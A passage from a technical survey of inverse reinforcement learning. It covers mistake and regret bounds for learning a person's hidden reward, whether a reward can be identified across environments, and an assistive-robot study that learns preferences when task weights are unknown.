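The 2017 paper doesn't include this argument, but *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) comes close to it. In one example, a map service suggests a route, then sees which one the user takes. The service has to learn the user's hidden weights for travel time, traffic and turns. Gollapudi and colleagues use a centroid method to limit the user's total loss, and one step of their proof shows that the number of rounds with a loss above ε is on the order of d · log(d/ε).

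The drawback of this centroid method is its computation time. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that it takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ steps per round, where T is the number of rounds. For d = 10 and a thousand rounds, that is about 10¹⁴ steps per round. A learner that cuts only after mistakes would have a simpler region to work with. It could also use an approximate centroid, because a cut near the centroid still removes a substantial share of the volume.

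### Limiting the total loss

A limit on the number of mistakes still allows a loss just under ε in every task. With ε = 0.1, the person's losses could total nearly 1,000 over 10,000 tasks without the learner making a single mistake. Research on *online inverse optimisation* therefore limits the total loss over all tasks. Its setting is the same, except that the person shows their choice every time.

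The centroid method keeps this total on the order of d · log T, and Sakaue and colleagues achieved the same with far less computation. Both limits grow with the number of tasks. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) gives a limit proportional to d for any number of tasks, but its method is too slow for all but small problems. In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) obtained a limit of the same order using only about d² arithmetic steps per round, plus the computation needed to find the best option for the current estimate. An AI system produced their main proof, which they verified.

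The lowest possible total is on the order of √d, if θ* and all the options lie within a ball of radius 1. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reached that order first, but without guaranteeing a practical running time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then brought the total below 13√d with an efficient algorithm. After each demonstration, the algorithm shifts its estimate of θ* in a direction that favours the person's choice. It takes longer steps in directions it has rarely explored than in familiar ones. If the estimate later moves far along a familiar direction, the algorithm treats that direction as less familiar again.

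Their setting has no task reward, but a known R cancels out here just as it does in the ellipsoid proof. In repeated IRL, θ* can have a length of up to √d, which raises the limit on the total loss to 12.75 · d, or 127.5 for d = 10. If the person steps in only when the loss exceeds ε, the learner can make at most 12.75 · d/ε mistakes. For ε = 0.1, the results compare as follows:

| | d = 10 | d = 100 |
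|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable in the worst case, on average | 5 | 50 |
| Limit with the centroid | 80 | about 800 |
| Limit with the ellipsoid | about 1,065 | about 121,000 |
| Limit with the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues | 1,275 | 12,750 |

The centroid gives the lowest limit on mistakes. But the total loss is limited to 127.5 only if the learner gets a demonstration whenever the person would have chosen differently, even if the difference is tiny. Sakaue points out that even with a limited total, the errors may never stop, because the learner may keep making smaller and smaller ones.

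### When the learner does find θ*

By Proposition 2 of Amin and colleagues, if no possible task could lead the learner into another mistake, its estimate must be within ε of θ* in every state. To see why, suppose the estimate c is off by more than ε in some state j. If the task reward is R = −c, the learner estimates that every option is worth zero. Given a choice between the reference state and state j, it is indifferent and may pick the worse one, even though the two really differ by more than ε. In the flower-bed example, the learner could make no more mistakes once its estimate was 7.5, exactly 0.5 from the true value.

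Even after a long run without mistakes, the learner can't be sure it has reached this point, because the difficult tasks may not have come up yet. It can be sure only if the region of candidates has become small in every direction, which nobody can guarantee when the learner doesn't choose its tasks.

Amin and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that can't change the environment but can set the task reward. How much it can learn depends on how much the available options differ. If every path that crosses the flower bed also crosses a gravel patch for the same length of time, the person's choices reveal only the combined penalty. Their *spread* score measures how much the options vary in the direction where they vary least. To calculate it, they subtract the average of the options' vectors from each vector and take the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix.

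Theorem 4 states that with K options and a positive spread, there is a sequence of on the order of d² · log(d/ε) task rewards after which the error in every state is at most

ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread.

With one unknown and two options, this formula is ε divided by the difference between the options. If one path spends a tenth of its discounted time on the flower bed and the other none, the error can be as large as 10ε. Since K can be enormous when every policy is an option, the learner may apply the formula to a small, varied subset. The theorem also assumes that the learner picks the worst option whenever it is indifferent, which it can't do on purpose without knowing θ*. So the theorem shows that an informative sequence exists but doesn't quite give a procedure for finding one.

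### Learning from single runs

So far, the person has judged whole policies and demonstrated complete occupancy vectors. In practice, a person is more likely to watch the machine do the task once. A single run may go well or badly by luck, so Amin and colleagues have the person judge each action instead. An action is an error if it leaves the person more than ε worse off than the best action would, even if the machine acts perfectly afterwards.

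The person then demonstrates what to do from the state in which the learner erred, because starting the task again might reveal nothing about the error. For example, if a machine has blocked a neighbour's car in a crowded street, its owner might start over, find an empty street, and never have to deal with the blocked car.

One demonstration is only a sample of what the person's policy does, so the learner averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut. With ten states, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, each demonstration has to last 48 steps, and the learner makes at most about 1,300 cuts.

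The batch size printed in Theorem 5 comes to 34 mistakes in this case, but that seems to be an error. The inequality in the proof requires 288 · ln(2/δ′)/ε² mistakes per cut, where δ′ is the permitted probability of failure per cut. This is about 313,000 per cut, or some 400 million in total. The larger batch size doesn't change the theorem's growth rate, roughly d²/ε², but the guarantee is of little practical use when outcomes vary by chance. When outcomes don't vary by chance, one long enough run shows nearly the whole occupancy vector, so the learner doesn't need batches.

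Judging single actions is stricter than judging policies, because a bad action in a state that the learner rarely reaches may hardly affect the policy's value from the start. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Amin and colleagues asked about this difference. The proof accounts for it by treating the state where the error occurs as the start of a new task, which is possible because tasks may start in any state.

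### What the person has to do

Amin and colleagues consider the demands on the person reasonable. The person only has to say whether the loss exceeds ε, and a policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't notice that it is worse than their own. The second argument is weak for safety, because a neighbour whose car is blocked in is worse off whether or not the machine's owner notices.

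The same reviewer wrote that a concrete example would support the claim better. Another found it hard to judge whether the approach would be tractable in interesting settings. A third wanted empirical results, which the paper doesn't have.

Supervision takes almost no effort in the map service example, because a driver who dislikes the suggested route takes another and the service can observe which one. But the driver is choosing the route anyway, so the machine saves them little effort. Someone who hands over a task completely has to inspect the proposed policy and compare it with the best one they can think of. The theorems limit the number of demonstrations to 80 or 1,065, but not the number of inspections. The person has to check every task until the learner has identified θ*, which may never happen.

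People also make errors. If someone demonstrates a policy worse than the learner's, the cut can remove θ* from the region, and the ellipsoid algorithm has no step for correcting this. Other methods are less sensitive to such errors. Sakaue and colleagues bound the learner's total loss relative to the person's actual choices, with an extra term that grows with the square root of the person's total shortfall, so quadrupling the shortfall only doubles the term. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) has a bound with the same square-root dependence.

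The person's demonstration doesn't have to be the best possible one, either. The ellipsoid proof requires only that it beat the learner's policy by more than ε. Cai and colleagues similarly note that their own algorithm requires only that the person always do at least as well as the learner. But they then measure the learner's loss against what the person did, so the loss is zero if the person accepts a mediocre proposal.

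This kind of feedback can be nearly useless when loss is measured against the best available option. Gollapudi and colleagues study a user who sees two suggestions and may choose anything at least as good as the better one. In one case they construct, with a very large number of options, any algorithm's total loss grows either exponentially with d or in proportion to the number of tasks. To prevent this, the user has to look beyond the learner's suggestions for something better.

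## How different must the observed environments be for a learned reward to transfer?

Two environments can be enough to recover a reward that works in every other environment, if the person's actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. If the consequences differ only slightly, the learner may need an enormous amount of data. Unlike the previous sections, most of the theory behind these results allows the reward to depend on the action as well as the state, and assumes that the person doesn't always choose the best action.

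### People who usually choose the better option

*Soft optimality* is a model in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones. In state s, the probability of action a is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where Q(s, a) is the discounted total the person can expect after taking a in s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. If λ is close to zero, the person almost always picks the best action. If λ is very large, they choose almost at random. Someone who maximises their reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how unpredictable these are, behaves in exactly this way (Q then includes the later entropy bonuses). The literature therefore also calls the model *entropy-regularised*.

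On the coffee run, where the penalties are 7 for the flower bed and 3 for the detour, a person with λ = 4 takes the detour 73% of the time. On the medicine run, where the detour's penalty is 15, they take it 12% of the time.

These frequencies show how strong a preference is, so the learner now learns more from watching the same errand again. The logarithm of the odds, log(0.73/0.27) = 1, equals the difference between the two penalties, divided by λ. A learner that knows λ can work out that the difference is 4. It can also rule out the zero reward, because a person who wanted nothing would choose each route half the time.

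### The visitor who seems to dislike the left path

Even exact frequencies leave some rewards indistinguishable. Suppose a park has a gate, a bench and a fountain. From the gate, the left path leads to the bench and the right path to the fountain, and visitors stay wherever they arrive. One visitor gets a reward of 1 for every step at the fountain and nothing elsewhere. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this visitor's total discounted reward from the gate is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for taking the right path and 0 for taking the left.

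A second visitor likes the bench and the fountain equally, at 1 per step, but has a penalty of 9 for taking the left path. For this visitor, the left path is worth −9 + 9 = 0 and the right path is worth 9. The two visitors therefore make the same choices. If λ = 3, each goes right 95% of the time.

Then the park swaps the paths:

| | Likes only the fountain | Likes both, dislikes the left path |
|---|---|---|
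| Old layout, left to the bench | 0 | 0 |
| Old layout, right to the fountain | 9 | 9 |
| New layout, left to the fountain | 9 | 0 |
| New layout, right to the bench | 0 | 9 |

A learner that inferred the second reward from the first visitor would now go to the bench 95% of the time, even though the visitor wants the fountain.

The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*. This means choosing any number φ(s) for each state and adding

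γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. In the park, φ is −10 for the bench and 0 for the gate and the fountain. Walking from the gate to the bench adds 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9, and each step spent on the bench adds −9 + 10 = 1. Over a whole path, the discounted terms cancel in pairs until only −φ of the starting state is left. Every path from the same start changes by the same amount, so the person's choices stay the same.

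As Cao and colleagues note, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping is harmless in every environment if it depends on the state the person actually reaches. A penalty of 9 for walking from the gate to the bench would apply to the right-hand path after the swap, and the learner would still choose the fountain. The error arises because the learner attached the penalty to the action "go left", which led to the bench only in the old layout.

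Cao and colleagues prove that shaping is the only ambiguity that remains when a learner knows a soft-optimal person's exact policy in one environment. For any choice of values v(s), exactly one reward produces both that policy and those values:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the expected v(s′).

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy places only n(k − 1) independent constraints on them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free, one for each v(s). In the park example, three of the six numbers are free.

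### What a second environment adds

A reward that fits the person's behaviour in two environments must satisfy this equation in both, with a separate list of values v for each. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if their sets of ambiguities overlap only in constants. The learner can then recover the reward up to a constant. The environments may differ in their dynamics or only in their discount factors.

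A change in discount factor helps because it separates an action's immediate reward from the rewards it leads to later. If the park's visitors had γ = 0.5, the fountain would be worth 1 from the gate. The first visitor would go right 58% of the time. For the second visitor, the left path would now be worth −8, and he or she would still go right 95% of the time.

The definition of value-distinguishing environments is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent calculation. Let T¹_a and T²_a be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For each action, write the two tables I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only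 if this matrix has rank

2 × (number of states) − 1.

The rank is the number of unknown values, across the two lists, that the equations determine. The one value left undetermined is the harmless constant. A learner can calculate the rank from the environments alone, before observing anybody.

For the park, the required rank is 5, but the old and swapped layouts together give only 4. They rule out the dislike of the left path, but they can't show how much the visitor enjoys standing at the gate, since no choice affects how long the visitor stays there. This matters only if visitors to the new park can wait at the gate instead of leaving at once. Observing the visitor in such a park would show how much they enjoy standing there.

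Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often a random slip replaced the intended move, 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other. So the environments don't have to look very different if the learner knows the person's policy exactly.

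In some cases, one environment is enough. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) considers tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and in which each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. The probability that a soft-optimal person takes a given path is proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, so the learner can infer how the person ranks entire paths. To infer the rewards of individual states and actions, the learner needs paths that are varied enough.

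On a chessboard, a walker who must move to an adjacent square at every step alternates between white and black, so their behaviour can't reveal whether they prefer white squares. If they may also stand still, some paths spend more time on white than others, and their preference shows. In their version of the result, Cao and colleagues prove that it is enough if the walker can stand still on the starting square, can reach every other square from there, and has at least one more step than the farthest square requires. A pair of round trips whose lengths have no common factor, such as two steps and three, also works if the task is long enough.

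The deadline provides much of the information about the reward here. On the last step, the person's choice depends only on the immediate reward, whereas earlier choices also depend on what comes later. This gives the learner a contrast similar to that from a change in discount factor. But the learner has to see how the person chooses at each stage, and the person's reward must not change as the deadline approaches.

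Actions also need to have some influence on which state comes next. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a random state. A person may value one state at 10 more than the rest, but they still choose at random, as someone with no preferences would.

### What the person cannot influence

That environment is extreme, but most real environments contain something that nobody in them controls, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if such a variable is part of the state, no number of observed environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. A person's actions don't affect the weather, so a dislike of rain lowers the value of every policy by the same amount.

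They therefore give a separate condition for the more modest goal of good behaviour in one particular new environment. A demonstration there must add no information about the reward beyond what the learner can infer from the two observed environments. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the matrix must increase its rank by exactly the number of states. If the condition fails, some reward fits both observed environments but leads to a suboptimal policy in the third.

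In one test, wind pushed a walker around a grid, and the state included the wind direction. Once the learner had seen four people, each with a different distribution of winds, further observations added nothing. It behaved optimally under winds it had not seen, although it never identified the reward.

Another test used a standard model of a company that invests while its productivity fluctuates randomly. The required rank was 799, and two environments gave only 552. The condition for transfer to a third environment still held, even though productivity fluctuated at least 15 times as strongly there. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the learner could recover all three weights exactly.

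The condition can fail when a machine has more control than the person it learned from. Suppose a tenant can't adjust the heating in their flat. A household robot can watch them for years without learning which temperature they prefer. This causes no mistakes as long as the robot can't adjust the heating either, but if somebody connects it to the thermostat, it has to choose a temperature without any information from the tenant's behaviour.

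### When two environments are barely different

A rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that the learner knows the person's policy exactly, but a learner with a limited number of demonstrations can only estimate that policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow for some error. They call a learned reward *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if, in every one, the optimal policy for the learned reward comes within ε of the best possible result under the person's actual reward.

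They construct an example in which the rank test succeeds but transfer fails. A person gets a reward of 1 in a good state and 0 in a plain one, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In one environment, the next state is good with probability 25%, whatever the person does. In the other, this probability is 75%, except that one action in the plain state lowers it by a small amount β. The rank test succeeds for every β above zero.

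The opposite reward, −1 for the good state, fits the first environment perfectly because nothing the person does there makes a difference. In the second, with β = 0.01, a person who likes the good state takes the harmful action about 49.8% of the time, and one who dislikes it about 50.2%. A learner would need well over 100,000 observed choices in the plain state to tell them apart with 95% confidence. With less data, it could easily infer the wrong sign for the reward. In an environment where the person can choose to remain in the good state, a learner with the opposite reward would stay there 36% of the time, whereas the person would stay 66%.

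Cao and colleagues had warned that their result would be unstable in such cases. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the problem with angles. The shaping terms that are possible in an environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, and the angles between two such subspaces show how much the ambiguities overlap. The smallest angle is always zero, because constants belong to both. The rank condition requires only that the second-smallest angle, ω, is above zero. Their theorem for two environments takes the size of ω into account:

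ε = C × ε̂ / sin²(ω/2).

Here ε̂ is how far the person's observed behaviour falls short of optimal according to the learned reward, and ε is the guarantee for every possible environment. When ω is small, halving it makes the guarantee four times weaker.

C depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and λ, and it can be huge. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than λ, the product of just two of its factors is about 2 × 10¹². The formula shows what helps, but it can't be used to decide how many demonstrations to collect in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that it covers the worst case and that it may be possible to improve it.

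An experiment on a windy grid tested the idea. The learner observed one person in a north wind and another in an east wind, then had to act in a south wind and in still air with the controls rearranged. As predicted, stronger wind made the first two environments more different, the angle grew, and transfer improved.

They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers approximately to a new one, provided the largest angle between the two environments is small. So a learner benefits from observing different environments, but if it has seen only one, it is safest in similar environments.

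### Choosing and combining observations

More demonstrations don't help with parts of the reward that none of the observed environments can reveal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-part limit on the loss in a new environment for a learner that chooses from a fixed set of environments. One part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, while the other stays the same until the learner gets access to a different kind of environment.

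The experiments in that paper used sets of ten random environments and 100 demonstrations, then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments:

| Demonstrations from | Environments that differ about equally | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| The most informative environment each time | 0.029 | 0.126 |

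Taking the environments in turn is nearly as good as choosing which to observe when they differ about equally, but choosing helps more when some are almost duplicates. In another test, with 100 mazes, the learner that chose its mazes needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as the other learner did with 100. It often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach. The simulated person wandered at random there, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

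A learner often has only one environment to observe. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for each state's average reward under some reference policy, which supplies the n missing numbers. In the park, though, this would mean deciding beforehand what the bench and the fountain are worth, which is what the learner was trying to find out.

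Their main result concerns how to use the data after this choice. The obvious method, estimating the reward in the old environment and then planning with it in the new one, carries errors in the estimate directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together, which removes the largest part of that effect, and they confirm the advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer, so a poor initial assumption would bias both.

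*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan et al., 2026) pools data from several agents that have different rewards in the same environment. It assumes that the table of these rewards has low rank, meaning each reward is a mixture of a few shared components. An agent then doesn't have to visit every state, as long as others do. This is closer to repeated IRL, because a fixed θ* plus a few kinds of task reward would also give a low-rank table. But low rank alone doesn't identify which component is θ*.

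### Separating the reward from the dynamics

*Adversarial IRL* handles shaping by limiting what the reward can depend on. It trains two models against each other. One is a policy that tries to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the other is a classifier that tries to distinguish the two. Fu, Luo and Levine build the classifier in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) around the sum

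g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb any shaping, which leaves g as the reward. After training, the learner discards h and uses g in new environments. Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set.

In the park, g cannot represent a dislike of the left path because it depends only on the state. This restriction is essential because only a state-only reward can be disentangled from all dynamics. *f-IRL* (2020) restates this result and adapts the theory to a method based on how often the person visits each state. However, some people dislike an action, such as climbing stairs, wherever it leads, and a learner restricted to state-only rewards has to attribute that dislike to states.

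The guarantee also requires all of the environment's states to be linked, a condition Fu and colleagues call *decomposability*. Two states are linked if the person can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The chessboard fails again because every move changes the colour of the square, so white squares are never linked to black ones. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that decomposability isn't always sufficient and replaces it with a condition on the rank of the transition table.

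None of this separates a person's intrinsic preferences from the task. A reward that adversarial IRL recovered perfectly from the coffee run would transfer to coffee runs in other gardens, but it would still include the coffee run's penalty per minute, so it would lead to the wrong route on a medicine run.

### Subtracting a known task reward

The theorems in this section assume that the person has the same reward in every environment. In repeated IRL, the total reward changes from task to task, but they still apply if the learner knows each task reward. Write Cao and colleagues' equation for task k, with total reward θ* + R_k, and move R_k to the other side:

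θ*(s, a) = λ log π_k(a | s) − R_k(s, a) + v_k(s) − γ × the expected v_k(s′).

The learner knows the first two terms on the right. The unknown values v_k enter as before, so the ambiguity in θ* depends only on the dynamics and the discount factor. Two tasks identify θ* up to a constant whenever their environments pass the test of Rolland and colleagues. Their condition for a third environment also applies, because adding the same new R to θ* and to its estimate does not change the difference between them. Amin and colleagues keep the discount factor fixed in their model, so the environments must differ in their dynamics.

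Changing the errand therefore doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity. If θ* can depend on actions, a hundred errands in the same park leave the same three numbers free as one errand does. The halving search could find θ* by changing only R because its θ* had just one number per state, which rules out most shaping. With that restriction, a soft-optimal person's exact choice frequencies in a single task can be enough to find θ*. Rolland and colleagues state the condition for this as a rank test on the differences between actions, and the stay-or-leave environment of the halving search meets it.

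A change of errand does help the learner find λ. The log-odds of taking the detour are (p − 3)/λ on the coffee run and (p − 15)/λ on the medicine run, where p is the penalty for crossing the flower bed. Suppose the learner observes detours on 73% of coffee runs and 12% of medicine runs, which are log-odds of about 1 and −2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 12/λ = 3, so λ = 4 and p = 7.

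Estimating p precisely takes many repetitions. With 100 runs of each errand, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7. High-stakes errands are the least informative because the person almost always takes the better route. If λ were 1, they would take the detour on only about one medicine run in 3,000. For a similar reason, the constant C in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem grows exponentially with the largest reward, which in repeated IRL includes R.

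The calculation also assumes that λ is the same on both errands, although people may well choose more carefully when carrying urgent medicine. If λ were 4 for coffee but 2 for medicine, the learner would calculate a penalty of 5.4 for the flower bed instead of 7, and more data would make that estimate more certain without correcting it.

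## What if the learner does not know how much a person cares about each task?

The calculation that put the flower bed's penalty at 7 used the value of a minute on each errand. If the learner doesn't know those values, other numbers fit the same choice frequencies equally well. For example, a person with λ = 4 and penalties of 10 for crossing the bed, 2 per minute on the coffee run and 6 per minute on the medicine run would also take the three-minute detour on 73% of coffee runs and 12% of medicine runs.

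A robot in somebody's home will often be in this position. It may know what counts as finishing a task but not how much the person cares about finishing it. For such cases, Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, proposed *observational repeated IRL*. The total reward in task i is

Y_i = θ + k_i R_i.

The robot knows R_i but not the weight k_i, a single number that measures how strongly this person cares about this task. Repeated IRL is the special case in which every k_i is 1. "Observational" means that the robot only watches and never proposes a policy for the person to correct.

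In one example, a robot sees someone stretching and infers that the person has trouble with a shoulder. When the same person cooks, the robot can account for some utensils being hard for them to reach. The robot knows what a finished meal is, but it doesn't know whether this person would put up with a sore shoulder to make one.

### Which assumptions go and which stay

The master's thesis *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning* (Woodworth, 2020) explains why corrections by demonstration don't suit this setting. Many people who need an assistive robot can't spot its errors, recreate the situation and demonstrate the best way to continue. The robot's body also differs from the person's, so the robot may be unable to copy the demonstration, and the person may not know the best action for a machine with wheels.

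The learner treats the task weight as unknown because people may care about the same task to different degrees. Two patients with the same exercise plan, for example, may differ in how much discomfort they will accept to complete it. A robot that assumes a fixed task weight would attribute the whole difference to their intrinsic preferences.

The method still assumes that θ is the same in every task and that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The robot must also know which task is under way. Woodworth and colleagues consider this reasonable because software can often recognise distinctive tasks, and clustering methods can group demonstrations by task when it can't. The robot doesn't need to know the size of the task reward, but it does need to know its direction, meaning the relative worth of everything within the task. If an errand rewards both speed and keeping a parcel dry, the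 robot can't learn how many minutes a dry parcel is worth by estimating k_i alone.

θ also takes on a broader meaning here. As Woodworth points out, somebody who can't lift their left arm behaves like somebody who would rather not. The robot can predict both equally well, but a therapist would want to know which it is.

Designers of simulated robots avoid the problem by choosing the balance between task and preferences themselves. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robots, adds to each task reward a preference reward based on contact force, speed and the number of separate touches. It sets the preference part at 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step. A robot working with a real person has to infer that share from the person's behaviour.

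### What the unknown weights leave open

In a single task, a learner can move part of θ into the task reward without changing anything. For any number c,

θ + k₁R₁ = (θ + cR₁) + (k₁ − c)R₁.

Even a learner that knew the total reward exactly couldn't tell a general concern from interest in the task. On the coffee run, R₁ is a penalty of 1 for each minute. The person may dislike walking, whatever the purpose, or may only want the coffee soon.

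The medicine run doesn't help because it also rewards speed. Its R points in the same direction as the coffee run's, and only k differs. The three people in this table choose the same routes on all coffee and medicine runs, however long the detour:

| | Crossing the bed (θ) | Each minute, on any walk (θ) | Each minute, for the coffee (k) | Each minute, for the medicine (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
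| Original person | 7 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Dislikes walking | 7 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All penalties doubled | 14 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

An errand with a different kind of reward can distinguish the original person from the one who dislikes walking. If the person is carrying a cake home and only has to avoid jolts, R₂ is a penalty for each stretch of cobbles. Neither route has cobbles, and the detour round the bed now takes 10 minutes. The original person goes round, because extra minutes carry no penalty for them on this errand. The person who dislikes walking crosses, because the detour carries a penalty of 10 and crossing the bed a penalty of 7. But the person with doubled penalties also goes round, and no errand of this kind will distinguish them from the original person.

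This holds more generally. Assume that every reward is zero in a reference state, which removes the harmless constants. Suppose the learner has watched each task in so many environments that it knows both total rewards up to a positive multiple, which by Amin and Singh's result is the most that behaviour can reveal if the person always acts optimally. Another explanation, with θ′, k₁′ and k₂′, then fits equally well if there are positive numbers a and b such that

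θ′ + k₁′R₁ = a(θ + k₁R₁) and θ′ + k₂′R₂ = b(θ + k₂R₂).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

(a − b)θ = (k₁′ − ak₁)R₁ − (k₂′ − bk₂)R₂.

If θ is not a mixture of R₁ and R₂, this is possible only if a = b. Since R₁ and R₂ are not parallel, both brackets on the right must also be zero, so k₁′ = ak₁ and k₂′ = ak₂. Then θ′ = aθ, so the learner has recovered everything except one overall scale.

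The condition on θ matters because the person's only general concerns may be time and jolts, which the two tasks reward. In that case, θ is a mixture of R₁ and R₂, and a and b may differ. The learner then needs a third task that rewards something else.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the known task reward set the scale of θ, and only a constant stayed ambiguous. Here the scale is unknown, and every new task brings another unknown weight. A learner that knows θ perfectly, apart from its scale, still can't predict whether the person will cross the flower bed on the way to catch a train, because it doesn't know how much they want to catch it. It can predict only choices between routes that are equally fast. Corrections wouldn't solve this, because n different tasks give the learner n more numbers to find, and it may make new mistakes for as long as new kinds of task arrive.

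### A rule for picking one answer

Since many combinations of θ and k fit the same behaviour, Woodworth and colleagues need a rule for choosing among them. They adapt a *maximum-margin* method, which develops the idea behind Ng and Russell's selection rule. Write μ(π) for the discounted feature totals of a policy π, and π_i* for the behaviour observed in task i. The learner minimises

|θ|² + B · |k − k₀|² + C · (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ),

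where |·|² is the sum of squared entries, subject to the following condition for every task i and every alternative policy π:

(θ + k_iR_i) · μ(π_i*) ≥ (θ + k_iR_i) · μ(π) + m(π_i*, π) − ξ_i.

The condition compares what the person did with what they could have done. Without the last two terms, the zero reward would satisfy it.

The *margin*, m, measures how different the two policies are. The observed policy has to score higher by at least that much, which excludes the zero reward. For example, if someone spends six minutes stretching their neck, a session with five minutes of the same stretch need only be slightly worse, while one spent entirely on the toes has to be much worse. This is plausible for many choices, but someone who likes neck and toe exercises equally and happens to choose the neck will seem to prefer it.

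People don't always behave optimally, so the learner may violate the condition in task i by an amount ξ_i, called the *slack*, with a penalty of C per unit. The higher C is, the more of the person's behavior the learner tries to explain rather than treat as error.

The first term, |θ|², penalises large intrinsic preferences. The penalty is smaller when the learner explains the behaviour without a general concern about walking.

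The middle term pulls every weight towards the same positive number k₀, which is 1 in the thesis. This reflects the expectation that people usually want to complete their tasks, at least somewhat. The term allows a negative weight, which would mean that the person wants the task to fail, but penalizes it.

The first two terms together determine how the learner divides a reward when the data do not. Suppose the learner has settled on a total penalty of 5 per minute for the medicine run and must split it into t, a general dislike of walking, and k, the urgency of the medicine. With B = 1 and k₀ = 1, it minimises t² + (k − 1)² subject to t + k = 5. This gives t = 2 and k = 3, although the person has t = 0 and k = 5. On the errand with the cake, this learner would expect a penalty of 20 for the ten-minute detour and cross the flower bed. A larger B would make the error worse by holding k closer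 to 1. A learner that also observed the errand with the cake could find the right split, but with few tasks, the answer depends heavily on B and k₀.

The designer also sets the overall scale. If the designer doubled the margin, k₀, and C, then θ and every k would also double, and no prediction would change.

Standard software can solve this problem because the objective is quadratic and the conditions are linear. However, there is one condition per possible policy, which is usually far too many to list, so Woodworth and colleagues suggest adding conditions gradually, as Abbeel and Ng did. The learner solves the problem with a few conditions, finds a policy that does better under the resulting reward than its condition allows, adds that condition and solves again.

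### Four people and a robot

Woodworth and colleagues tested the method on exercises that protect office workers from repetitive strain injury. The participants were three women and one man aged 20 to 24, mostly students who spent much of the day at a computer. Each did about two sessions a day from Monday to Friday of one week, for roughly 40 sessions in total.

The robot was a Double, a screen on a wheeled stand with adjustable height, and the participant was alone in the room with it. It greeted the participant, showed a piece of advice from a physical therapist and offered a menu of 16 exercises, a standing and a non-standing version for each of eight body parts. The participant chose an exercise, watched a video of it and did it for as long as they liked, then chose another. The robot offered a break after five minutes of exercise and ended the session after ten.

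The therapist's advice served as the task reward. There were six sets of advice, each for a different problem, such as poor neck posture or irritated wrists. For each set, R_i was positive when the participant completed the recommended exercises and zero otherwise. The researchers encouraged participants to do whatever they wanted regardless of the advice, so k_i stands for how much the advice influenced them, with k_i = 0 for a participant who ignored it.

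This setup fits the model well and shows why the ambiguity matters. Someone who stretches their neck after reading advice about neck posture may be following the advice or may like neck stretches anyway. The learner can tell which only from sessions with other advice. With about ten sessions and six sets, each participant saw a given set fewer than two times on average, so most weights are based on one or two sessions.

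The learner recorded which body part each exercise targeted, how long it lasted and whether the participant stood. It also kept running counts of body parts and positions, along with the squares of these counts and the products of successive counts. The squares allow a fourth neck stretch to be worth less than the first, so the learner can detect a preference for variety. If the counts cover eight body parts and two positions, these features require 30 weights for each person, before any for duration. Ten short sessions can't determine that many weights without relying heavily on the penalty terms.

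### What the three measures show

Woodworth and colleagues considered it infeasible to obtain a person's true preferences, so they couldn't check θ directly. They measured the method's performance in three other ways.

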